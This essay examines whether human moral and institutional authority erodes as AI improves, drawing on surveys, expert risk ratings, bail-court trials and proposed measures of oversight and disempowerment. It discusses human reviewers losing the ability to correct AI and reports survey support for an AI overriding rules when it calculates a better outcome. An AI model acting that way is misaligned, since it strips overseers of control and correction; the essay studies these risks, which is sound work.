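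The evidence on routine human review of algorithmic decisions isn't encouraging. From 2014 Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but did so in 0.58% of cases, according to early figures published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group. Researchers put this down partly to lack of time and fear of supervisors. There was no agreed standard for which group a person belonged in, so even if the algorithm was nearly always right, the clerks had no proven record to rely on. In 2022 Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, and concluded that people mostly can't provide the required oversight.

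Reviewers can also respond to a recommendation for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. Almog and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Alex Albright in which recommendations of leniency changed judges' bail decisions even though the information about risk stayed the same. One explanation is that judges expect less blame for releasing a defendant if the algorithm recommended release. Concern about blame would then work in the defendant's favour, though a recommendation to detain could presumably protect judges from blame too.

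Review works much better in the two sports, where the machine checks the person rather than the reverse. The player who stands to lose starts the review, the reviewer has its own evidence about where the ball went, and everybody sees the result within seconds. The Polish clerks had little time, no separate evidence and no way to learn whether they had been right. A law could copy parts of the sports system by letting the affected person trigger the review and by giving the reviewer time to examine the case before seeing the machine's answer. The reviewer would still lack anything like the camera footage that shows which answer was correct.

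### How far sport can stand for morality

Tennis shows that an institution can go from occasional machine review to full replacement in less than twenty years and discard its fallback in the process. It also shows that the change can happen before the rules are ready, since nobody had settled what an umpire could do when the machine made no call. A court or hospital could make both mistakes. Baseball gives reason to doubt that replacement is inevitable, although one season is too short to tell whether its compromise will last.

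Sport is much weaker evidence that respect for a machine spreads from facts to values. Two players who disagree about a line call agree on the rule that a ball beyond the line loses the point, so they only need to know where it landed. The two daughters could agree about their father's chance of waking and still disagree about what to do. Tennis has relied on Hawk-Eye for line calls for two decades, but umpires still decide which players deserve a penalty.

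The strike zone may be a better guide to what could happen to moral decisions. Baseball had to choose a number before it could replace a judgement with a measurement. At present the hospital's committee asks whether the man would have wanted to go on living like this. The hospital could instead adopt a rule that treatment ends when the estimated chance of waking falls below 5%. The AI system could then settle nearly every case, and its record would be excellent, but whoever chose the 5% would have made the moral decision, perhaps years earlier and without meeting the daughters.

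## What the public and experts say in surveys

Few people in the available surveys want AI to make decisions like the 5% rule for them, though many would welcome its help. More than a third think AI could decide better than their politicians. People can consistently hold both views, because deciding well is different from having the right to decide. But surveys often don't separate the two, and some results also partly reflect a general dislike of politicians.

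### Trust in automation

Milella and Cabitza (2026) use "algority" in *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* to mean the tendency to treat an algorithm as an authority where one might otherwise defer to a human expert. They surveyed 610 people in Italy between November 2022 and January 2024, starting with computer science students in Milan and asking participants to recruit others. More than 60% of the sample were under 26.

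Participants said whether they would prefer a person, an AI or both together to make the decision in a criminal judgment, a job interview and a credit application. They said how much they would rely on an algorithm's predictions about jobs and romantic matches, and on a navigation system when a friend suggested a different route. They also rated general statements about trusting automation, how well automated systems perform, and respect for authority.

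Trust in automation predicted willingness to defer better than the other two attitudes did, but only weakly. Its statistically reliable correlations with the answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.26, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so trust accounted for roughly 2% to 7% of the variation in those answers. Trust was most closely related to willingness to replace human experts, but even that relationship almost vanished when Milella and Cabitza compared a higher-trust group with a lower-trust one. They call the practical implications minimal.

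These correlations don't show how many people would let an AI judge them, since they could be the same whether a tenth or nine-tenths of the participants would. Milella and Cabitza report that participants favoured hybrid decisions, such as a human judge with AI support. This fits the court experiments, in which giving a person the final say removed the fairness gap. People who attached more importance to authority were slightly less willing to let an AI judge a crime, perhaps because they had human authorities in mind.

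### Would AI decide better than politicians?

Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys, covers far more countries. The Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public views on AI for developers and governments, surveys about 1,000 people from up to 70 countries in each round. Participants answer questions and vote on each other's explanations. The project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 37% of participants in 2025 agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives.

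The project has asked this question several times, and its article *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that slightly more people agreed in each successive round between March and August 2025. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* puts agreement at about 38% in the fourth round, and the Collective Intelligence Project's article on the ninth round puts it at 36.6%. Even with a random sample of 1,000 people, chance could move such a figure by about three percentage points in either direction. Agreement therefore seems to have stayed roughly level, though the series is short.

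In 2021, IE University in Spain reported that 51% of Europeans favoured cutting the number of national parliamentarians and giving the seats to an algorithm. That survey used a different sample and question from the later one that found 37%, so the lower figure doesn't show that enthusiasm has fallen. The IE question also involved having fewer politicians, which some voters would welcome regardless of what replaced them.

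Neither survey series shows how opinion differs between countries today. The Collective Intelligence Project says it doesn't aim for precise national figures. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries, but it measures how aware of AI people are, how worried or excited they feel about it, and whether they trust their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate it. It doesn't measure whether they would trust AI to replace their government.

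### Distrust, competence and the right to decide

Global Dialogues asked about several attitudes that headlines tend to run together. The table shows how much the answers differ.

| What participants said | Round | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They trust elected officials to act in their best interests | Fourth | 28% |
| They trust their chatbot to act in their best interests | Fourth | 58% |
| AI could make better decisions for them than government representatives | Fourth | 38% |
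| They would most like an AI to make community decisions on their behalf | Ninth | 3.7% |

The low trust in elected officials is a judgement about politicians and could exist without AI. In the ninth round, nearly half of participants said that one thing stopping them from having a say in community decisions was that their view would change nothing. People who feel this way might rate almost any alternative above their representatives. Agreement that AI could decide better is closer to a belief in AI's competence, but it is still a comparison with politicians, so it could rise because AI improved or because politicians disappointed people.

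The 58% figure shows how easily these attitudes get mixed up. Tech and Social Cohesion describe it as the share who trust their chatbot to act in their best interests, while *How the World Lives with AI* describes it as the share who trust chatbots more than elected representatives. The fourth-round figures imply that at least 30% trusted their chatbot and didn't trust elected officials, but they don't show how the remaining participants compared the two. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* says that 58% thought AI could make better decisions than local elected representatives. The same organisation reports 37% elsewhere, so the 58% is probably the trust figure attached to the wrong question.

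Wording also explains much of the gap between the 36.6% who think AI could decide better than representatives and the 3.7% who want it to decide for their community. When participants were asked how they would most like community decisions handled, 49.7% chose to decide themselves with an AI helping them understand the issues, and only 8.4% wanted another human to decide on their behalf. So the 3.7% partly reflects a reluctance to let anyone else decide, including elected representatives.

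Of the roughly 12% who wanted somebody or something else to decide, about three in ten chose the AI, which is fairly close to the share who think AI could do better than politicians. This group is small and probably unusual, so the similarity may be a coincidence. But it suggests that the two results conflict less than they seem to, and that a question offering only a choice between politicians and AI will make rule by AI look more popular than it is.

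The best evidence on the right to decide comes from questions that assumed AI would decide more accurately than humans. Even then, 70.6% of participants said that AI should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% that it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed with one participant's explanation that humans should decide because they are the ones affected. That explanation is close to Estlund's position, since it gives a reason for human authority that would still hold even if machines were more accurate.

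Some participants, however, may not have accepted the premise that the AI was more accurate. They may still have pictured a chatbot that recently gave them a wrong train time, and their "never" might soften as they saw better systems. The ninth round measured these answers only once, so it can't show whether they are changing. A sizeable minority took the other side, with 28% agreeing in 2025 that an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome.

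People are more willing to give AI limited roles. Given a choice between a longer meeting in person and an AI that quickly applied existing rules, a third would prefer the AI. Only 13.5% would base new policies or rules on common ground identified by AI. Similarly, Nyilasy's participants were more comfortable with machines that enforce standards than with machines that set them. In all four civic areas that the Collective Intelligence Project lists, more people chose AI than humans for help with a decision. On how to spend local taxes, for example, 47.8% wanted help from AI and 28% wanted help from humans.

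The Collective Intelligence Project calls such assistance "democratic empowerment" and contrasts it with "democratic surrender", in which AI takes over the decision. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a voter who asks AI to explain a tax proposal still makes the final choice, but Hackenburg's experiments suggest that the explanation could strongly influence that choice. The project notes that 26.6% would let an AI represent their arguments and 9.5% would let one attend a meeting in their place, and warns that surrender could become the default.

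### Chatbots and community leaders

Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, reports that 56.6% of participants trusted AI chatbots, compared with 44.2% for faith and community leaders. These figures come closest to measuring moral authority, and she describes them as a shift from traditional moral authorities to digital ones. A single comparison can't show a shift, because trust in faith leaders may have been just as low before chatbots existed.

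Trusting a chatbot also means something different from trusting a priest. A chatbot mostly does what its user asks, while a priest may tell her to forgive her brother or give up her Saturday. She could trust the chatbot more in everyday matters without thinking it has any say over how she should live. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) similarly describes comparing chatbots with elected officials as somewhat like comparing apples and oranges.

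Participants trusted family doctors and public research institutions more than chatbots, so low trust in politicians doesn't extend to all human experts. They also trusted chatbots far more than the companies that make them, which 34.6% trusted. If an AI system took over a public decision, people might come to see it as acting for its developer and trust it less.

All these figures come from people with reliable internet access who signed up for online research. In the ninth round, 67% were under 35. Such a group probably includes few people who dislike computers, so the figures may overstate the general public's trust in AI. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that results in this field depend heavily on sampling, timing and how researchers frame the question.

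### What 272 experts worry about

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, read what the others wrote, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

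For each risk in their own field, experts estimated the probability of each of five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. The probabilities added up to 100%. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. Experts made one set of estimates assuming that organisations and governments would add no new safeguards against AI risks ("business as usual"), and another assuming that they would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

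| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with practical efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Competitive dynamics and power centralisation are largely structural risks, and experts rated them about as severe as the deliberate misuse of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. The five average ratings differ by only 0.05 points, so their exact order means little. Experts gave misuse a somewhat higher chance of causing a catastrophe, but the 95% confidence intervals for misuse and power centralisation overlap heavily. They estimated the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at about 17%, close to their figure for competitive dynamics.

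Experts thought practical efforts would do less about power centralisation than about competition between developers. One pointed out that the companies building AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which helps them stay ahead. Saeri and colleagues connect this with an argument much like Kulveit's.

The risks most relevant to human judgement ranked lower. Loss of human agency was not among the five most severe risks, or among the five that experts most often named as a top concern. Overreliance on AI came 20th for severity but eighth when all the experts, including those from other fields, picked the three risks that worried them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts from other fields may respond to whichever risks are most prominent, or that experts care about something the severity scale misses. An expert could also reasonably think that overreliance will affect nearly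 everyone but is unlikely to kill a million people.

These ratings are much stronger evidence of what experts fear than of what will happen. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how often they occur. The experts were also specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered through a public form. People who choose to study a danger may be unusually worried about it, and reaching agreement over three rounds would not remove a bias that most of the panel shared. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do.

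The size of the estimates is another reason for caution. Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Treating those risks as independent would imply at least about an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes, but Saeri and colleagues warn against this because catastrophes are probably correlated and nobody asked the experts for a combined estimate. "Catastrophe" can also sound worse than what it describes, because a financial loss that met the $100 billion threshold would count even if nobody died.

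The scale measures sudden damage better than slow institutional change. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture severe harm from a security failure than from a gradual social shift. A town that slowly stopped accepting its ethics committee's decisions might suffer a real loss that wouldn't rate as severe on the scale. A low rating for agency or overreliance is therefore weak evidence against the erosion hypothesis, and a high rating wouldn't have confirmed it.

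A much smaller poll came closer to the question of who should decide. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* describes a workshop on AI and democracy where 57 participants voted on 33 statements. The one they rejected most was that by 2036 humans will be better off handing decisions to AI agents because people don't know what they want. Someone could accept that prediction and still reject the statement because of the unflattering reason it gives.

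## What evidence would reveal an erosion of legitimacy

The erosion hypothesis predicts that people will accept human moral decisions less readily as machines improve, but none of these surveys shows whether they do. To test this, researchers would have to measure the standing of human judgement repeatedly and rule out other causes of any decline. People might respect a hospital's ethics committee less because they have come to distrust hospitals. They might also be excited about AI because it is new, or rely on it simply because it does part of the job better.

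The table suggests a test for each of the five steps from skill to authority.

| Step | What to measure | Result that fits erosion | Result that counts against it | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI visibly beats people where answers can be checked | Contest results, and whether the public believes them | Belief in AI's superiority rises with its record | The record improves but few people notice or believe it | Advertising and novelty |
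| People infer moral competence | Ratings of AI's moral judgement after it succeeds at something unrelated | Moral ratings rise too | Only ratings of the skill people saw rise | Models really do give better moral answers |
| People defer on moral questions | How often they drop a provisional verdict after seeing AI's, with no reasons given | This becomes more common over the years | It stays rare, or people move only for good reasons | Justified reliance, tiredness or fear of blame |
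| Going against AI needs an excuse | Rulings, policies and contracts that demand reasons | They demand reasons for departing from AI but not for following it | They demand reasons for both, or only on factual points | Justified reliance on an accurate tool |
| Institutions hand over authority and people lose the ability to correct AI | Formal powers, and errors that staff catch | Powers move to AI and staff catch fewer errors | Powers stay or return, and staff still catch errors | Budget cuts, or general distrust of the institution |

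The most direct measurement is whether people accept human decisions they disagree with, and it belongs alongside every row. A town could take the first three steps, asking AI about everything and often following its advice, and still accept the committee's verdicts.

General distrust should also lower trust in institutions that don't use AI, so a survey about the committee should include some of those for comparison. Any effect of novelty should fade after a few years. If people's reliance on the system is justified, it should depend on the system's accuracy, so they should rely on it more for prognosis than for the verdict, and less after it makes mistakes.

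### Surveys about the right to decide

A survey could describe a case in which the committee and the AI system disagree, and ask four questions. Which is more likely to be right? Which should have the final say? Would you accept the committee's decision even if you thought it was wrong? Does the committee owe the family a special explanation for going against the system? If only the answers to the first question change over the years, people have come to think the system more accurate, but the committee has kept its legitimacy. The closest existing questions are those in which Global Dialogues told participants to assume AI was more accurate, but the project has so far reported them for only one round.

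Slow erosion is hard to detect with samples of the usual size. Suppose that half the public says the committee should have the final say, and that a survey organisation interviews 1,500 people now and a different 1,500 later. The standard error of the difference between the two percentages, which describes how much it would vary by chance, is

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,500) ≈ 1.8 percentage points.

Two surveys have an 80% chance of detecting a real change in support, at the usual 5% significance level, if the change is about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference between them, or roughly 5 points. If support fell by one point a year, the surveys would have to be about five years apart. Detecting the fall after a single year would take about 39,000 people in each survey.

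More survey waves help somewhat. Six annual surveys of 1,500 people could detect a steady fall of about 4.3 points over the five years, and would show whether the fall began before the hospital bought its system. Interviewing the same people each time can also detect smaller changes, though some drop out and those who remain may be unusual. These figures assume simple random samples, and online panels generally do worse. With about 1,000 people in each round, Global Dialogues could easily miss a change of four or five points between two rounds.

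### An experiment with an unrelated skill

An experiment could test whether a machine's skill by itself lowers people's opinion of human judges. Researchers would randomly assign participants to watch an AI either beat experts or lose to them at a task unrelated to ethics, such as forecasting commodity prices. All participants would then read about an ethics committee and rate, on separate scales, the committee's right to decide and the AI's.

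The erosion hypothesis predicts that people who had watched the AI win would give the committee a lower score, not just give the AI a higher one. Another group should watch a brilliant person beat the same experts. If the committee's score fell just as far in that group, the cause would be seeing someone cleverer beat the experts, rather than anything specific to AI.

This experiment would be easy to run, since Myers and Everett have already varied an imaginary AI's intelligence and would mainly need to add a rating of human judges. It would show only a first reaction, so the researchers should ask participants again some months later. Most of the opinion change in Hackenburg's experiments had faded by then.

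### Courts and hospitals that adopt AI at different times

Institutions rarely all adopt an AI system in the same year, so researchers can compare early adopters with later ones. Suppose acceptance of ethics committees' decisions falls from 70% to 62% in towns whose hospitals adopt AI in 2027, and over the same period from 70% to 66% in towns whose hospitals won't adopt it until 2030. The four-point fall that both groups share probably has another cause, such as growing distrust of hospitals. The additional four-point fall in the early-adopting towns is the estimated effect of adoption.

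That estimate assumes the two groups of towns would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The assumption fails if hospitals buy AI because their committees are already in trouble. Several surveys before the first adoption would help check it, and a health service that planned to introduce the system everywhere could choose the order by lottery. Because the method compares two changes, it needs about twice as many people per survey to detect an effect of the same size.

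Researchers can also randomise within one court. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports interim results from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether to release arrested people without a deposit or require cash bail. A risk-assessment tool made a recommendation in all 1,891 cases, but the judge saw it in only about half of them, chosen at random. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases where it was hidden and 24.5% of cases where it was visible.

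The difference of 5.6 points measures how much the recommendation influenced the judge. It is fairly small, and the judge's decisions became no more accurate. A court could repeat the trial every few years to see whether this influence was growing. It would then have to distinguish deference from learning, perhaps by showing the judge the tool's reasons in some cases and only its conclusion in others.

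So far, evidence from criminal courts gives the erosion hypothesis little support. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk-assessment tools, mostly in the United States, and concluded that the tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often override them. But most of these tools use older statistical methods and don't predict very well. One review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found that pretrial tools scored from 0.64 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Judges may be overriding these tools because none has been accurate enough to persuade them.

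### Whether departing from AI needs a reason

If people start having to justify going against AI advice, some of the evidence will appear in court rulings, malpractice complaints, hospital policies and insurance contracts. Legal researchers could collect these documents each year and record what they require of people who follow AI advice and of people who depart from it. A hospital that requires written reasons only for departures is treating the AI's advice as the default, while requiring them in both cases is ordinary record-keeping.

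Researchers would need to code disagreements about facts separately from disagreements about values. For example, an AI system might recommend withdrawing a patient's treatment when a hospital committee decides to continue it. If the committee rejected an accurate prognosis, it is reasonable to ask why. It would be a clearer sign of erosion if the hospital accepted that the committee had the prognosis right but still demanded a special justification for continuing treatment because the system had recommended withdrawal.

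The best-known rulings so far lean towards requiring human judgement. The Amsterdam court faulted Uber because its staff had contributed too little to decisions about drivers, and Colombia's Constitutional Court said that AI may not replace judges. But published rulings are an incomplete record, and insurers don't usually publish what they demand of hospitals. A norm might govern daily practice for years before it appeared in a ruling.

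### Two offices with the same override rate

Override counts are easy to collect but can mislead. Two benefits offices each use a machine to help decide claims. In each office, staff reach their own view first and disagree with the machine in 100 cases, and in each case either the staff or the machine is right. Each office's staff override the machine in 20 of those cases, and every override is correct.

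| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 100 | 100 |
| Staff were right | 20 | 50 |
| Correct overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Correct judgements that staff gave up | 0 | 30 |
| Correct final decisions | 100 | 70 |

Both offices have an override rate of 20% and are always right when they override. But staff in the second office gave up 30 correct judgements, so 30 people received the wrong decision. The ordinary log would not show this because it records only the final decision.

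*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a measure that would reveal the difference. "Relative self-reliance" is how often people keep their answer when they were right at first and the advice was wrong. The first office scores 100% and the second 40%. Someone who ignores the machine completely also scores 100%, so we also need to measure how often people accept correct advice when they were wrong at first. In the paper's experiment, 46 people diagnosed invented patients before and after seeing AI advice. With an AI that recommended dengue fever far too often, they kept 75% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, but accepted its correction in only 12% of the cases where they were wrong and the AI was right.

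Researchers have not agreed on a standard measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 studies that objectively measured whether people relied on AI when they should. They argue that neither trust nor a simple rate of agreement can show this. Twenty of the studies used novices, so they provide little evidence about experienced judges or doctors.

The calculation is harder to apply to moral decisions because it requires knowing who was right. Even in bail decisions this is only partly known, since nobody learns how a person held on cash bail would have behaved if the judge had released them. An ethics committee could count how often its members abandon a provisional verdict after seeing the machine's, which would measure the machine's influence without assuming that either side was right.

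### What staff can still do without the system

*AI's Real Danger Is What It Does Well*, Šucha's Social Europe essay on lost institutional judgement, proposes a "dependency index", the gap between staff's performance with AI and their performance in periodic tests without it. Šucha, who used to run the European Commission's research centre, points to aviation, where pilots fly by hand to stay in practice.

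The gap alone can be misleading. In the earlier example, the committee decided 80 of 100 cases correctly by itself and 94 with the AI system, a gap of 14. If a better system raised the joint score to 98, the gap would grow to 18 even though nobody had lost any skill. If the committee's own score fell to 76 and the joint score to 90, the gap would still be 14, and the index would not show the decline. Institutions should therefore publish both scores.

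Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, avoid part of this problem with a measure based only on the unassisted score. They divide the change in that score between two "AI-off" tests by the time between them, so a fall from 80 to 76 over four years gives −1 point a year. They also propose a dependency ratio, the machine's solo score divided by the joint score. For the original committee this is 90/94, or about 0.96, which they would class as AI-dominated even though the committee catches errors that the machine misses. They describe these classes as rough guides and have tested the measures only in a simulation.

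Output can stay good while people lose the ability to correct the machine. Suppose a hospital's AI system makes a serious factual error in 10 of 1,000 cases a year, and skilled reviewers catch eight of them. Years later, less practised reviewers catch only two, so uncorrected errors rise from 0.2% to 0.8% of cases, an increase that a busy manager might attribute to chance. Then a faulty update raises the system's errors to 100 in 1,000 cases. The less practised reviewers miss 80 of these, whereas the skilled reviewers would have missed 20.

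The hospital could plant errors to test its reviewers before the faulty update arrives. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests sending reviewers examples that they ought to flag and seeing whether they do. With 50 planted errors, the hospital could easily tell the two groups apart. A reply to the post points out that such tests favour mistakes somebody has thought of and ignore incentives. For example, a reviewer might spot a real error but keep quiet because she fears being liable for it.

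### Proposals for measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes a wider set of measures. For the economy, it suggests tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without human supervision. For culture, it suggests tracking the proportion of widely consumed material that people created. For politics, one of its suggestions is to track the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it.

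They acknowledge that many of these systems have no outside reference point for judging how well they serve people. They also leave open how to tell AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. This distinction matters a great deal here, because a legislature might use AI to draft every bill and still understand the bills better than before. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that adoption figures don't capture this distinction and suggests interviewing the people who use the AI.

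Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, track the number, minimum size and membership of decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a question if their members agree. For example, a six-member ethics committee that needs four votes has 15 minimal decisive coalitions (those that need every member), all human. Suppose the hospital then rules that an AI system's recommendation stands unless five members object. The system and any two members can now settle a case in favour of its recommendation, which gives 15 minimal coalitions that include AI. The only purely human ones are the six groups of five.

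This measure would detect a change that an ordinary reading of the rules might miss, since the committee still has six members and can still say no. It is less suited to detecting deference, because a count based on the rules wouldn't change if the rules stayed the same but everyone began voting for whatever the system recommended. Moon and Boudreaux also model agenda control, in which AI shapes the options that people see. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) reports that they are developing "agency audits" to assess how new models would affect human decision-making.

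Other attempts, such as Sharma and colleagues' grading of Claude conversations, measure narrower things. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes surveying AI developers about how they use AI in high-stakes decisions, such as which models to train and release, and how closely people oversee it. *I started with a workplace question* describes a survey of 299 employees in British organisations, in which people who used AI daily reported the most signs of dependence on it. These were self-reports from a single point in time, and the survey didn't test whether anyone's ability had declined.

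None of these measures would show whether the public still thinks people have the right to decide. They are more useful for tracking the last of the five steps, and for distinguishing an erosion of legitimacy from a loss of influence that occurs while everyone still respects human judgement.

### Early warnings and proof

In the RAND interview, Boudreaux lists three trends to watch: how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI handles. Hospitals could track the first two with records like those *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) recommends, including clusters of overrides and the time staff take to process the system's output. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) predicts that where organisations speed up AI deployment without strengthening human authority, machines will initiate more decisions and human approval will become a formality.

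These signs could appear early, but they are ambiguous, as with the radiologists who rejected fewer of an AI's findings in its second year. A fall in overrides doesn't prove anything, but it is a good reason to plant some errors and ask staff why they agreed.

Convincing evidence of erosion would require several consistent results. People who saw an AI succeed at something unrelated would have to rate human moral judgement lower. Acceptance of human decisions would also have to fall further where institutions adopted AI than where they hadn't, and the fall would have to last after the novelty wore off. If AI kept improving for ten years and large surveys found no such fall, that would seriously weaken the erosion hypothesis. A rise in support for human decisions would be stronger evidence against it, and would fit the resistance that Jedlička expects.

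Even proof of erosion wouldn't show that the damage was permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes losing influence from losing every realistic means of restoring it. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check whether they could return decisions to people. A court could do this by switching off its AI system for a week and checking whether cases still progressed.

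Institutions could game most of these measures. A hospital that had to show an override rate of 5% could tell its committee to override trivial recommendations. Staff might leave a file open over lunch to lengthen the recorded decision time. An office that expected regulators to punish a decline in unassisted skill would have reason to do badly on the first test. Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions, which an institution could meet by having people merely sign off on the AI's recommendations.

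Outside auditors and unannounced tests would make this harder. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that nobody who benefits from the approval of AI output should oversee it, and that employers should drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that overriding the AI must not harm anyone's career, and that training should include cases where the AI is known to be wrong. These conditions would also make the records easier to interpret, since fewer people would agree with the AI just to protect themselves.

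### Which data exist, and who could collect the rest

The best evidence is on AI performance, because contests and benchmarks regularly publish results. Experiments have tested how people rate intelligent machines, but not whether this changes their view of human judges. Chatbot companies hold the best records of people asking for moral verdicts. Some hospitals log when doctors override AI, but the logs seldom include what the doctor thought before seeing the AI's answer. Court rulings are mostly public, but a change might appear sooner in the contracts and policies held by insurers and hospital lawyers.

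Survey organisations could add the four questions about final say and acceptance to studies they already run. Health services and court administrations could require staff to record a provisional view, and could also plant errors and publish how staff score without AI. Insurers could report whether they ask a doctor for reasons when she follows AI as well as when she doesn't. Regulators may have to require such checks, because a hospital gains little from discovering that its reviewers miss most of the AI's mistakes.

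The surveys are the most urgent because researchers can't go back and ask a town's residents what they thought of their ethics committee before the AI system arrived. Old contracts and rulings will still be available to code in 2035.
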